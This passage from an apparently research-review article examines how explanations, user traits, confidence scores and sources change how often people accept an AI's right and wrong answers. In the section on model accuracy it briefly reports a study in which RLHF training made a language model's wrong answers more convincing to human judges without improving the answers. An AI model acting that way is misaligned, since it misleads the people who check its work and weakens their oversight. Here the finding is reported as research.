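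| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In the paper's results, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did, and even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. These results don't fit very well with the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the others were "persuasive but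 not informative".

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, which fits the one-sidedness mechanism. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 7-point difference from the bare answer could easily be chance. An opposing argument may also just make people more doubtful in general, as Bansal and colleagues' highlights for the opposite answer may have done.

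In the same experiment, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had already answered. Participants still said in 83% of cases that these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% for R1's own reasoning. An explanation evidently doesn't have to describe how the model worked to seem helpful.

When people found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. People seem to have treated reasoning they found helpful as evidence for the answer, and to have judged more accurately when unhelpful reasoning made them doubt it. They may also have found the reasoning more helpful because they already believed the answer.

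In the mazes, written directions that were hard to use didn't detectably increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. They should have if the mere presence of reasons were enough to convince people. But the directions were real explanations, and some participants may have made the effort to follow them. Empty explanations would be a cleaner test. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and others in which uninformative explanations raised trust in a recommendation system nearly as much as real ones, though trusting a system isn't the same as accepting a wrong answer from it.

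### Do explanations mainly persuade?

Researchers who think that explanations mainly persuade can point to experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. According to *PaperTrail*, this happened in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The longer explanations in the news experiment had much the same effect. On this view, language models are so good at producing plausible reasons that a plausible reason is little evidence that the answer is right.

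Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that earlier experiments used the wrong conditions. They suggest that Bansal and colleagues' review task was too easy for explanations to help much, and that the LSAT explanations were too hard to use. Both suggestions are plausible, but they were made after the results were known. If every failure can be blamed on an easy task or a difficult explanation, no result could show that their account is wrong. A fair test would first measure the effort of solving and checking, perhaps by how much pay people would give up to avoid each, and then predict where explanations will help.

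A review by Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, offers some support for attributing contradictory results to study conditions. They found such contradictions on both automation bias and the benefits of explanations, and blame poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users. However, some of the contradictions came from systems with a similar level of automation, so better descriptions alone may not resolve them.

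The evidence on weak incentives is also mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that paying for accuracy made people seek and follow a language model's advice less often and improved their accuracy. But Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of performance bonuses among 2,784 people checking AI-suggested figures from company reports. People in that experiment did correct fewer errors when each correction took extra work. Paying for accuracy may not help much if people don't notice that there is anything to check.

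There is stronger evidence that the quality of the explanation matters. People accepted far more errors when a route was written than when the same route was drawn. ChatGPT-5's explanations of LSAT questions helped students correct errors as well as accept right answers, which persuasion alone wouldn't do. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people detected errors in a model's reasoning most accurately when they could explore it as an interactive graph. *PaperTrail* reports that showing sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. A source could have helped the reader in the bridge example, who had no other way to check the date.

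The persuasion view seems right about explanations that readers can't check, and the cost-benefit account seems right about explanations that make an error visible. The experiment by Palod and colleagues can't distinguish between the two views, because the researchers deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't solve. This made checking hard, and both views predict that people are easy to persuade when checking is hard.

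None of these experiments separates anchoring from effort. That would require varying whether people see the AI's answer before or after choosing their own, while keeping their thinking time the same. Adding groups shown no reasons, empty reasons, one-sided reasons and two-sided reasons would test the other possible causes of persuasion. Researchers could then test people on new items without the AI to find out whether they had learned anything.

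## Which people agree more with the AI?

Personal traits, like explanations, can make people accept more of an AI's answers. This can raise their accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another, depending on how often the AI is right.

### Attitude to AI

The largest test of attitudes is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether the value was correct. Experts had already determined the correct values, so the reference labels were fairly reliable.

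The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, imitating common mistakes of language models, such as taking a figure from the wrong year. Workers saw no explanations, so the results describe how people respond to an answer alone.

A week before the task, some of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The researchers invited all 3,187 respondents back, and 1,230 completed the task. The other 1,554 workers had not taken the survey, so they had no attitude score.

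People with a more favourable view of AI agreed with it more. They let more errors through and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the version of the task. The more sceptical half of the survey group caught more errors but also rejected more of the correct values.

The accuracy result depends heavily on how often the suggestions were wrong. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value, so accepting every suggestion would have scored 43% and rejecting every suggestion 57%. Accepting an extra 10 percentage points of both right and wrong suggestions would lower accuracy by about 1.4 points on these tables, but raise it by 8 points with an AI that is right 90% of the time. Sceptics might well do worse than enthusiasts with an AI that accurate.

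Nobody checked the tables without suggestions, so we also can't tell whether scepticism made people look harder or the sceptics were better at reading tables. The workers without an attitude score performed much like the survey respondents who liked AI. Beck and colleagues consider these workers the best guide to ordinary annotators, because few projects ask about attitudes before hiring.

The experiment also varied three features of the task at random. One was the accuracy of the first three suggestions, which were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven tables. They may have judged each suggestion separately or already had firm views about AI, and some probably didn't notice the early errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026)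 found that people needed to learn the right answers before they could adjust to a bad chatbot. With that feedback, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%.

Half of the emissions workers could earn the performance bonus, but it had no consistent effect. The bonus was £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, which may have been too small or too hard to win.

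The remaining change required half of the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and these workers rejected fewer suggestions than the others. As a result, they missed more errors but also kept more of the correct values. They were slightly more accurate than the other workers in a simple comparison (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), but the regression showed no difference in accuracy. The drop in rejections appears in both analyses, so it is the safer finding.

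Other research links attitudes to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often (r = 0.425). Reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice, but only 7% of the variation in how often they used its explanations. The correlation can't show which came first, since people may report relying on an AI because they have noticed themselves following its advice. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people who were more optimistic about AI were also more likely to use it for a task when they had the choice. That choice affects who sees the AI's answers, but using the AI isn't the same as agreeing with it.

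The right attitude can't make up for missing knowledge. The emissions workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule and required understanding the rule to spot.

### Expertise

Xu, Hu and others compared lay people with doctors in a study of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed results below come from their 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*.

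The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the photographs and wrong on two. Everyone judged each photograph with and without the AI, and each person saw one kind of explanation. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. This table shows how many percentage points the AI's help added to or took from people's accuracy:

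| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| A heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. The loss was significantly larger than with the bare answer (p = 0.035). Because there were only two possible answers, these figures also measure the change in agreement with the AI. Agreement rose by about 15 points with written explanations and about 10 with the bare answer, so the agreement gap widened by about 7 and 5 points, respectively.

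If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the written explanations would leave them worse off than the bare answer only if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, though. Missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole, and most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and could enter up to three diagnoses. On their own, they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help added 21.5 percentage points. The AI's answer alone added 25.8 points and the written explanation added 17.7, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.268). When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw.

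The paper concludes that physicians resist the AI's errors. The lead author, quoted by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. They were so rarely right on their own that they had few correct diagnoses to lose. With hundreds of possible diseases, they could replace many of their own wrong diagnoses with different wrong ones from the AI without becoming less accurate. To rule this out, we would need to know how often they entered the AI's wrong diagnosis.

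The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which allows a fairer comparison. They called participants "deferential" if the only cases they got right were ones the AI also got right. Students were more likely than physicians to be deferential (p = 0.037), as were people with less expertise in skin disease.

The definition also fits someone who ignores the AI and happens to misjudge the cases the AI got wrong. A lay participant who is right 70% of the time alone would miss both of the AI's errors 9% of the time by chance. For one who is right 60% of the time, the chance is 16%. The study found that deferential lay people had been less accurate without the AI (65.8% against 72.5%), but the definition makes some difference of this kind almost inevitable.

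Physicians were also less independent when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. Among those who read written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Physicians' final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders.

Specialists may benefit more from explanations than general physicians do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% when they saw only the AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

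Experienced specialists follow an AI's wrong suggestions less often than inexperienced ones, but they still follow some of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on 19.8% of mammograms, the moderately experienced on 24.8% and the most experienced on 45.5%. In the tumour-cell study, more experienced pathologists also relied on the AI less.

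Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed the research and found mixed results on whether experts show automation bias at all. They also note that experts can often decide from the raw data, so they depend less on reasons for a particular recommendation. This should make automation bias weaker when experts do tasks from their own work. But the radiologists were doing such a task, and even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The AI's first ten suggestions had all been right, which was meant to build the radiologists' trust.

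Experts can also trust an AI too little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the teaching decisions of experienced tutors with those of online workers who had never tutored. The novices followed the AI more and accepted more of its errors, but they were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. In the emissions study, by contrast, accepting more suggestions went with lower accuracy. The results most likely differ because the AI in the tutoring study was right much more often.

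Novices don't always agree with the AI more, however. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. The students followed its wrong advice most often, and the least experienced physicians came second. Yet these two groups were the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, which a single rate of agreement would have hidden.

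*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), an early study of annotation, suggests that explanations can widen the difference between stronger and weaker annotators. In active learning, people label the cases for which a model's predictions are least certain. In this study, 36 online workers judged whether people in a census dataset earned more than $80,000 a year. One group of 12 saw no prediction, another saw the model's prediction, and the third also saw a bar chart of the factors behind it.

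Workers who had done well in the practice round gave better labels when they saw the chart than when they saw the prediction alone, while those who had done badly gave worse ones. A larger share of the predictions that the weaker workers accepted were wrong. This makes sense because a worker who knows how age or occupation relates to income can see when the model gives one of them too much weight.

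### Experience with AI and knowledge of it

The same study found that experience with AI changed how explanations affected trust. Workers with no AI experience trusted the model a great deal if they never saw its predictions, and far less if they saw its predictions and the reasons for them (p = 0.05 for the difference between experienced and inexperienced workers). The study measured trust with a questionnaire about whether the model was ready for use, so experience might change people's opinion of a model without changing how often they accept its labels.

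*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to the AI's answer. When the person was right and the AI was wrong, people with AI experience switched 32.3% of the time and those without it 40.2%. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, the figures were 47.1% and 51.0%. Experienced people switched less in both cases, but the difference was larger when switching was a mistake.

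The kind of explanation seemed to matter more than experience. When only the AI was wrong, written explanations misled inexperienced people 73.3% of the time, while bar charts misled experienced people 59.0% of the time. Each percentage comes from a small slice of the data, covering one kind of explanation and one level of experience, so it could easily change in a new sample. In the news experiment, workers who had used AI for labelling leaned slightly the other way and seemed more willing to change their answers, though that could also be chance.

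Studies of AI literacy, or how well a person understands AI, get different results depending on how they measure it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own literacy highly relied on an AI assistant more, even though they thought it less competent. The paper cites other research in which people who scored lower on an objective test of AI literacy were more receptive to AI. People who rate their own literacy highly may just be confident, perhaps too confident in their ability to spot AI's mistakes.

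*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied warnings about the risks of asking a language model for health information, and measured AI literacy by objective knowledge. Warnings reduced trust less among people who knew more about AI. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, only people with high literacy became more confident about when to rely on the model, perhaps because a warning is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to act on it. The study did not test whether literacy changed the effect of warnings on agreement with the AI or with the truth, so these results are only indirect evidence about agreement.

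### Thinking style, confidence and personality

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of demanding thought, is the trait researchers most expect to protect people from an AI's errors. In the meal experiment, people who scored high on it seemed to benefit more from cognitive forcing, but the evidence was fairly weak.

Jones and colleagues offer some of the best evidence that people with a higher need for cognition are more likely to resist an AI's arguments. In their four experiments, people answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot told to argue for a particular answer. Afterwards they completed a questionnaire with ten subscales on how easily others persuade them. Need for cognition was the only subscale linked to resisting the AI after a correction for the number of tests. The link was weak and didn't appear consistently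 in the individual experiments. People who knew the subject were not clearly better at resisting the AI.

A larger experiment found no sign that need for cognition improves accuracy. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate (p = 0.78). The reported estimate implies an odds ratio of 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to 1.25, so a large difference in accuracy is unlikely. Cau and Spano didn't test whether people with high need for cognition agreed with the AI less. They could have accepted fewer correct predictions and fewer wrong ones, and been just as accurate.

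The rest of the evidence is mixed. Cau and Spano note that Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence in their maze experiments that need for cognition changed how explanations affected over-reliance. The mazes may have been so hard that nearly everyone was tempted to accept the AI's answer. Cau and Spano also describe two studies by one research group on music recommendations. In the first, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. The follow-up found no such effect, possibly because its explanations were always visible, while people in the first study had to open them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, need for cognition didn't predict whether people chose to use AI (p = 0.50).

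Confidence is more consistently related to agreement. Students solving visual puzzles switched to the AI's answer less often when they were sure of their own, and the pathologists showed a weaker version of the same pattern. These studies measured confidence in a particular answer, not how confident someone is in general. Whether confidence helps people reach the correct answer depends on whether they tend to be confident when they are right.

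Broader personality traits are even harder to interpret. *Personalized to Persuade* found that more agreeable people relied on the AI less, although earlier research had linked agreeableness to more trust in AI. In the knee X-ray study, some associations between personality and accuracy reversed when the researchers changed the reference labels.

### Age, sex, ethnicity and politics

In the emissions study, workers aged 35 and over accepted fewer errors than younger ones, and those aged 35 to 54 were also more accurate. Men were more accurate than women and rejected fewer correct values. Black workers accepted more errors and were less accurate than Asian American workers, the comparison group. White workers also accepted more errors than Asian American workers, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly different.

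Because no group worked unaided, these patterns could reflect an effect of age, sex or ethnicity on how people respond to AI, but they could equally reflect who had seen this kind of table before or had more time for a low-paid task. Beck and colleagues suggest that demographics may stand in for less visible traits. In the news experiment, there were no clear differences by political party or news reading.

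### Why the findings are unstable

Much of the disagreement between studies is what we would expect from chance. If a researcher runs independent tests on ten traits that have no effect, using the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 40%. With two outcomes for each trait, such as agreement with the AI and agreement with the truth, the chance is about 64%.

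*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reported three significant results among ten moderation tests, more than chance would usually produce. Correcting for ten tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. At that threshold, the effect of AI literacy on confidence remains significant (p = 0.001), but the effect of need for cognition doesn't (p = 0.019).

Moderation also takes far more data to detect than an average effect. Suppose an experiment has just enough people to measure the average effect of an AI's advice. To find out whether the effect differs between enthusiasts and sceptics, the researchers must estimate it separately in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate is less precise, and the difference combines both errors, so its margin of error is twice that of the average effect. The study needs four times as many people to detect a difference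 as large as the average effect, and 16 times as many if the difference is half that size.

Small studies that find a difference also tend to exaggerate it. If the AI's effect is really 5 points larger for enthusiasts, and the standard error of that difference is also 5 points, only an estimate of about 10 points or more will be statistically significant. Anyone who reads only the significant results will think the difference is at least twice its true size, and a careful replication will probably seem to fail.

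The active-learning study has most of these problems. It had 12 people in each group, and only 11 of the 36 participants said they knew nothing about AI, fewer than four per group on average. The researchers tested three traits against several outcomes, starting with every possible interaction and removing those that weren't significant, which tends to make the remaining effects look more certain than they are. Several of the main findings about traits had p-values of 0.03 to 0.05. These findings are worth testing in a larger study, but they aren't a sound basis for choosing annotators.

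Even a study with hundreds of participants can miss real links between accepting the AI's errors and personality or thinking style if each person sees very few errors. Every lay participant in the skin study saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong, so a person's rate of accepting errors could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky guess could lower it from 100% to 50%.

The link between attitude and missed errors in the emissions study is better supported than most of these findings, because Beck and colleagues predicted in advance that attitudes would matter and had attitude scores for 1,230 people. But each worker had only four scored errors to catch, all on one kind of task. A project that wanted to hire sceptics would first need to test them on its own data, with an AI that makes mistakes about as often as the one it uses.

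## Which features of the model and its explanation change agreement?

A project has more control over its AI than over its annotators' attitudes. It can choose a more accurate model, show or hide a confidence score, change the explanations, and decide whether to tell annotators that the advice comes from an AI. These choices can change how often people agree with the AI, but the effect often differs depending on whether the AI is right or wrong.

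### How often the AI is right

A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but people may accept a larger share of them, partly because checking finds an error less often. For example, an annotator might object to 60% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. In 1,000 labels from an AI that is right 80% of the time, the annotator would make 120 justified objections and 80 mistaken ones. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the annotator would make 30 justified objections and 95 mistaken ones. The annotator is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but most of the objections to the more accurate AI are mistaken, and someone who notices this will probably object less.

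The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) found a similar pattern in software that detects hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Larger models hallucinated less, but the detectors had more trouble finding the hallucinations that remained. This result is partly arithmetic, because the detectors' score depends in part on the share of flagged statements that are really false. That share tends to fall as errors get rarer, just as the share of justified objections fell from 60% to 24% in the example. People may also struggle with different errors than software does.

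Annotators can't safely save their effort for the difficult items. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do better on questions people find easy, but that people couldn't fully rely on larger and more heavily trained models in any range of easy questions.

The best evidence that some models' errors are harder for people to spot comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is a common training method that rewards a model for the kinds of answers people prefer. Wen and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. The training made the model's wrong answers more convincing without making it any better at answering questions or writing programs. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers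 that they judged to be correct, rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

Few experiments vary the size or general ability of the model while keeping the task the same, and the recent ones don't settle whether people accept a larger share of a stronger model's errors. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Each person had an assistant that searched the manual and answered using a Llama 3 model in one of three sizes (3, 8 or 70 billion parameters). At every size, people with the assistant were significantly more accurate than the model alone. Their satisfaction differed little between sizes, so people may not notice much when they have a weaker model. But accuracy and satisfaction don't show how often people repeated the model's mistakes, and participants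 could also check the manual themselves.

With a chatbot, the AI's accuracy also depends on what people ask it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared GPT-4o and a small Llama model on benchmark questions, with and without human users. In 116 conversations, the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that the Llama model always got right on its own. The model gave the right answer in only 23% of these conversations. It gave a wrong answer in 43% and no clear answer in 34%, often because the user had asked a related but ambiguous question. A researcher who took the benchmark answer as the AI judgement would count all 116 conversations as under-reliance, although in most of them the user never saw the right answer. Both experiments used models from 2024, so they can't show how people respond to the errors of today's much stronger models.

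### Do people notice when the AI gets worse?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people could make diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors they saw, the less they used it. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the TRR 318 research programme at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which people trusted an AI less as its advice got worse, and their trust didn't fully recover when the advice improved. If a project replaces a poor model halfway through, annotators might therefore reject too many of the new model's correct labels. However, early errors made no meaningful difference in the emissions study, where nobody told workers which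 suggestions were wrong.

When people don't notice an AI's mistakes, its accuracy largely determines their own. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments where people could choose to consult a chatbot. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and incorrect advice about 80% of the time. Overall, people were right 71% of the time when the chatbot was right and about 31% when it was wrong. People working without it were right 46% of the time. At those rates, access to the chatbot would raise people's accuracy if it were right more than about 38% of the time.

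An AI that is usually wrong can make people much less accurate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could answer "I don't know". With AI advice, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. If both are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Many people who would have admitted that they didn't know must have given a wrong answer instead.

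### How sure the AI sounds

A confidence score is most useful if it shows whom to believe when the person and the AI disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave the answer that counted.

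For one question, the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and it correctly answered nitrogen. One agent made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer, but anyone who trusted the more confident agent would have been wrong.

Across the tournaments, using the AI's confidence scores to settle disagreements between people and the AI worked about as well as guessing. The scores may still have been informative on other questions, because an AI may be confident and correct on many easy questions, where people already agree with it, but badly calibrated on the harder ones that cause disagreements. The agents also came from different developers, so a 90% score from one could mean something quite different from a 90% score from another.

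Agreement from an AI can also make people keep a wrong answer. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong first answer and the other agent gave the correct one, the team did not adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. However, a mistake made by both people and an AI is probably a tempting one, so some of these teams may have kept their answer even without the agent's support.

Making an AI sound more certain can improve people's accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI counterintuitively enhances human decision making and performance* describes an experiment that exaggerated the AI's confidence in both its right and wrong answers. People became more accurate because the AI was better at the task than they were and they had been giving its advice too little weight. Exaggeration would probably make people less accurate if the AI were worse than they were, as would an explanation that only persuades.

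The opposite approach is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. TRR 318 reports that telling people to be sceptical hardly changed how they used the advice. More specific warnings may work better. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, told people in a simulated medical task what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong, phrased either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk limited the AI's influence more.

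In a second experiment, 93% of the people who received information about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who received none. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly (24.4% and 20.5%).

### Concepts, examples and heatmaps

The form of an explanation can make a large difference to how often people accept errors. In Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, 1,200 online workers identified three similar species of wild bee in photographs. They labelled ten photographs alone, ten with an AI's help and another ten alone. There were six groups of 200, each with a different kind of help. These are the rates at which they agreed with the AI on photographs it had misclassified:

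| Shown with the AI's label | Agreement with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3% |
| Confidence score | 52.3% |
| Score and concepts (TCAV method) | 45.3% |
| Score and concepts (CoProNN method) | 47.7% |
| Score and similar examples (Gradient Similarity method) | 63.0% |
| Score and similar examples (Representer Point method) | 69.1% |

The concept-based explanations showed small image patches that represented visual features and marked each as relevant or irrelevant to the AI's label. The example-based explanations showed the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data that it had classified the same way.

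Everyone who saw an explanation also saw a confidence score, so the fair comparison is with the 52.3% group, who saw the score but no explanation. Compared with that group, concepts lowered agreement with the AI's errors by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and examples raised it by about 11 to 17. Compared with people who saw neither a score nor an explanation, concepts made no difference and examples raised agreement by about 16 to 22 points.

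The way the system chose the examples may explain why they were so persuasive. When the AI mistook one species for another, the worker saw three photographs that resembled the bee and supported the wrong label, but none that supported the right one. Examples of the most likely alternative species might have helped workers notice the mistake, but the experiment didn't include them.

Accuracy across all the photographs was much the same in every group. People who saw examples may also have accepted more correct labels, or there may have been too few misclassified photographs to affect the total. The pool had only 45 photographs, and the AI got just some of them wrong, so a few particularly misleading ones could have had a large influence. Chiaburu and colleagues also give no significance tests for these agreement rates and don't show how often people would have chosen the same wrong species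 without the AI. In the skin study, lay people lost only 2.4 points more on the AI's errors with similar images than with a confidence score, so examples may not always be as harmful as they were in the bee study.

The idea that a more helpful explanation can also lead to more shared errors predates today's language models. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), 62 workers decided whether faces looked angry or happy. They saw only the pixels of each face that a heatmap method had ranked as most important to an AI's prediction, starting at 5% of the pixels and increasing in steps to 60%.

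Of the three heatmap methods, people answered most accurately with Guided BackProp. They also tended to match the AI's wrong predictions most often with this method when between 6% and 19% of the pixels were visible. Biessmann and Refiano take this as a sign that more intuitive explanations lead people to copy more errors.

Another possible explanation is that people answered "I don't know" much less often with Guided BackProp. Giving more answers can produce more matches with both the right answer and the AI's wrong one, even if nobody defers to the AI. The screen also seems to have shown the partial face without the AI's label. If so, people reached the same wrong answer from the same pixels rather than copying the AI's answer.

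### Sources and contradictions

For language models, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* measured the effects of explanations and sources separately. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither:

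| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 28.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 32.8 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 18.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 26.9 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the agreement rates, because the AI was right exactly half the time. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers but fewer wrong ones. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers (p = 0.002).

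People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because most would have picked the wrong answer without any AI. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The 28-point gap for bare answers therefore overstates the AI's influence. The differences between the rows are more informative, since the researchers assigned the kinds of response to questions at random.

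Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who saw links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were unusually good, because the researchers had checked that they were real and relevant. A model that invents sources, or cites pages that don't support its answers, could easily produce worse results.

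Other research suggests that the mere presence of sources sometimes sways people. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people judging language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that people tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or looked similar to the question. Coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. But explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams give up wrong answers 12% more often, perhaps because players could compare those clues with what they had just heard.

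Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answer. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of them in Brazil. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

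The drop is substantial, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The size of the drop is uncertain because the contradictions weren't randomised. They arose naturally in the explanations for just three of the twelve questions, and people might have found those three answers less believable anyway. A better test would add a contradiction to some copies of an explanation and leave the others unchanged.

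### What the explanation points to

Explanations of the same form can have different effects because they contain different information. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed 600 people 14 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, 8 right and 6 wrong. One group saw no explanation, a second saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband".

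Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender rather than the job. They also rated the AI less fair when the words concerned gender, at 2.54 out of 5 compared with 3.53. Across both groups with explanations, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%.

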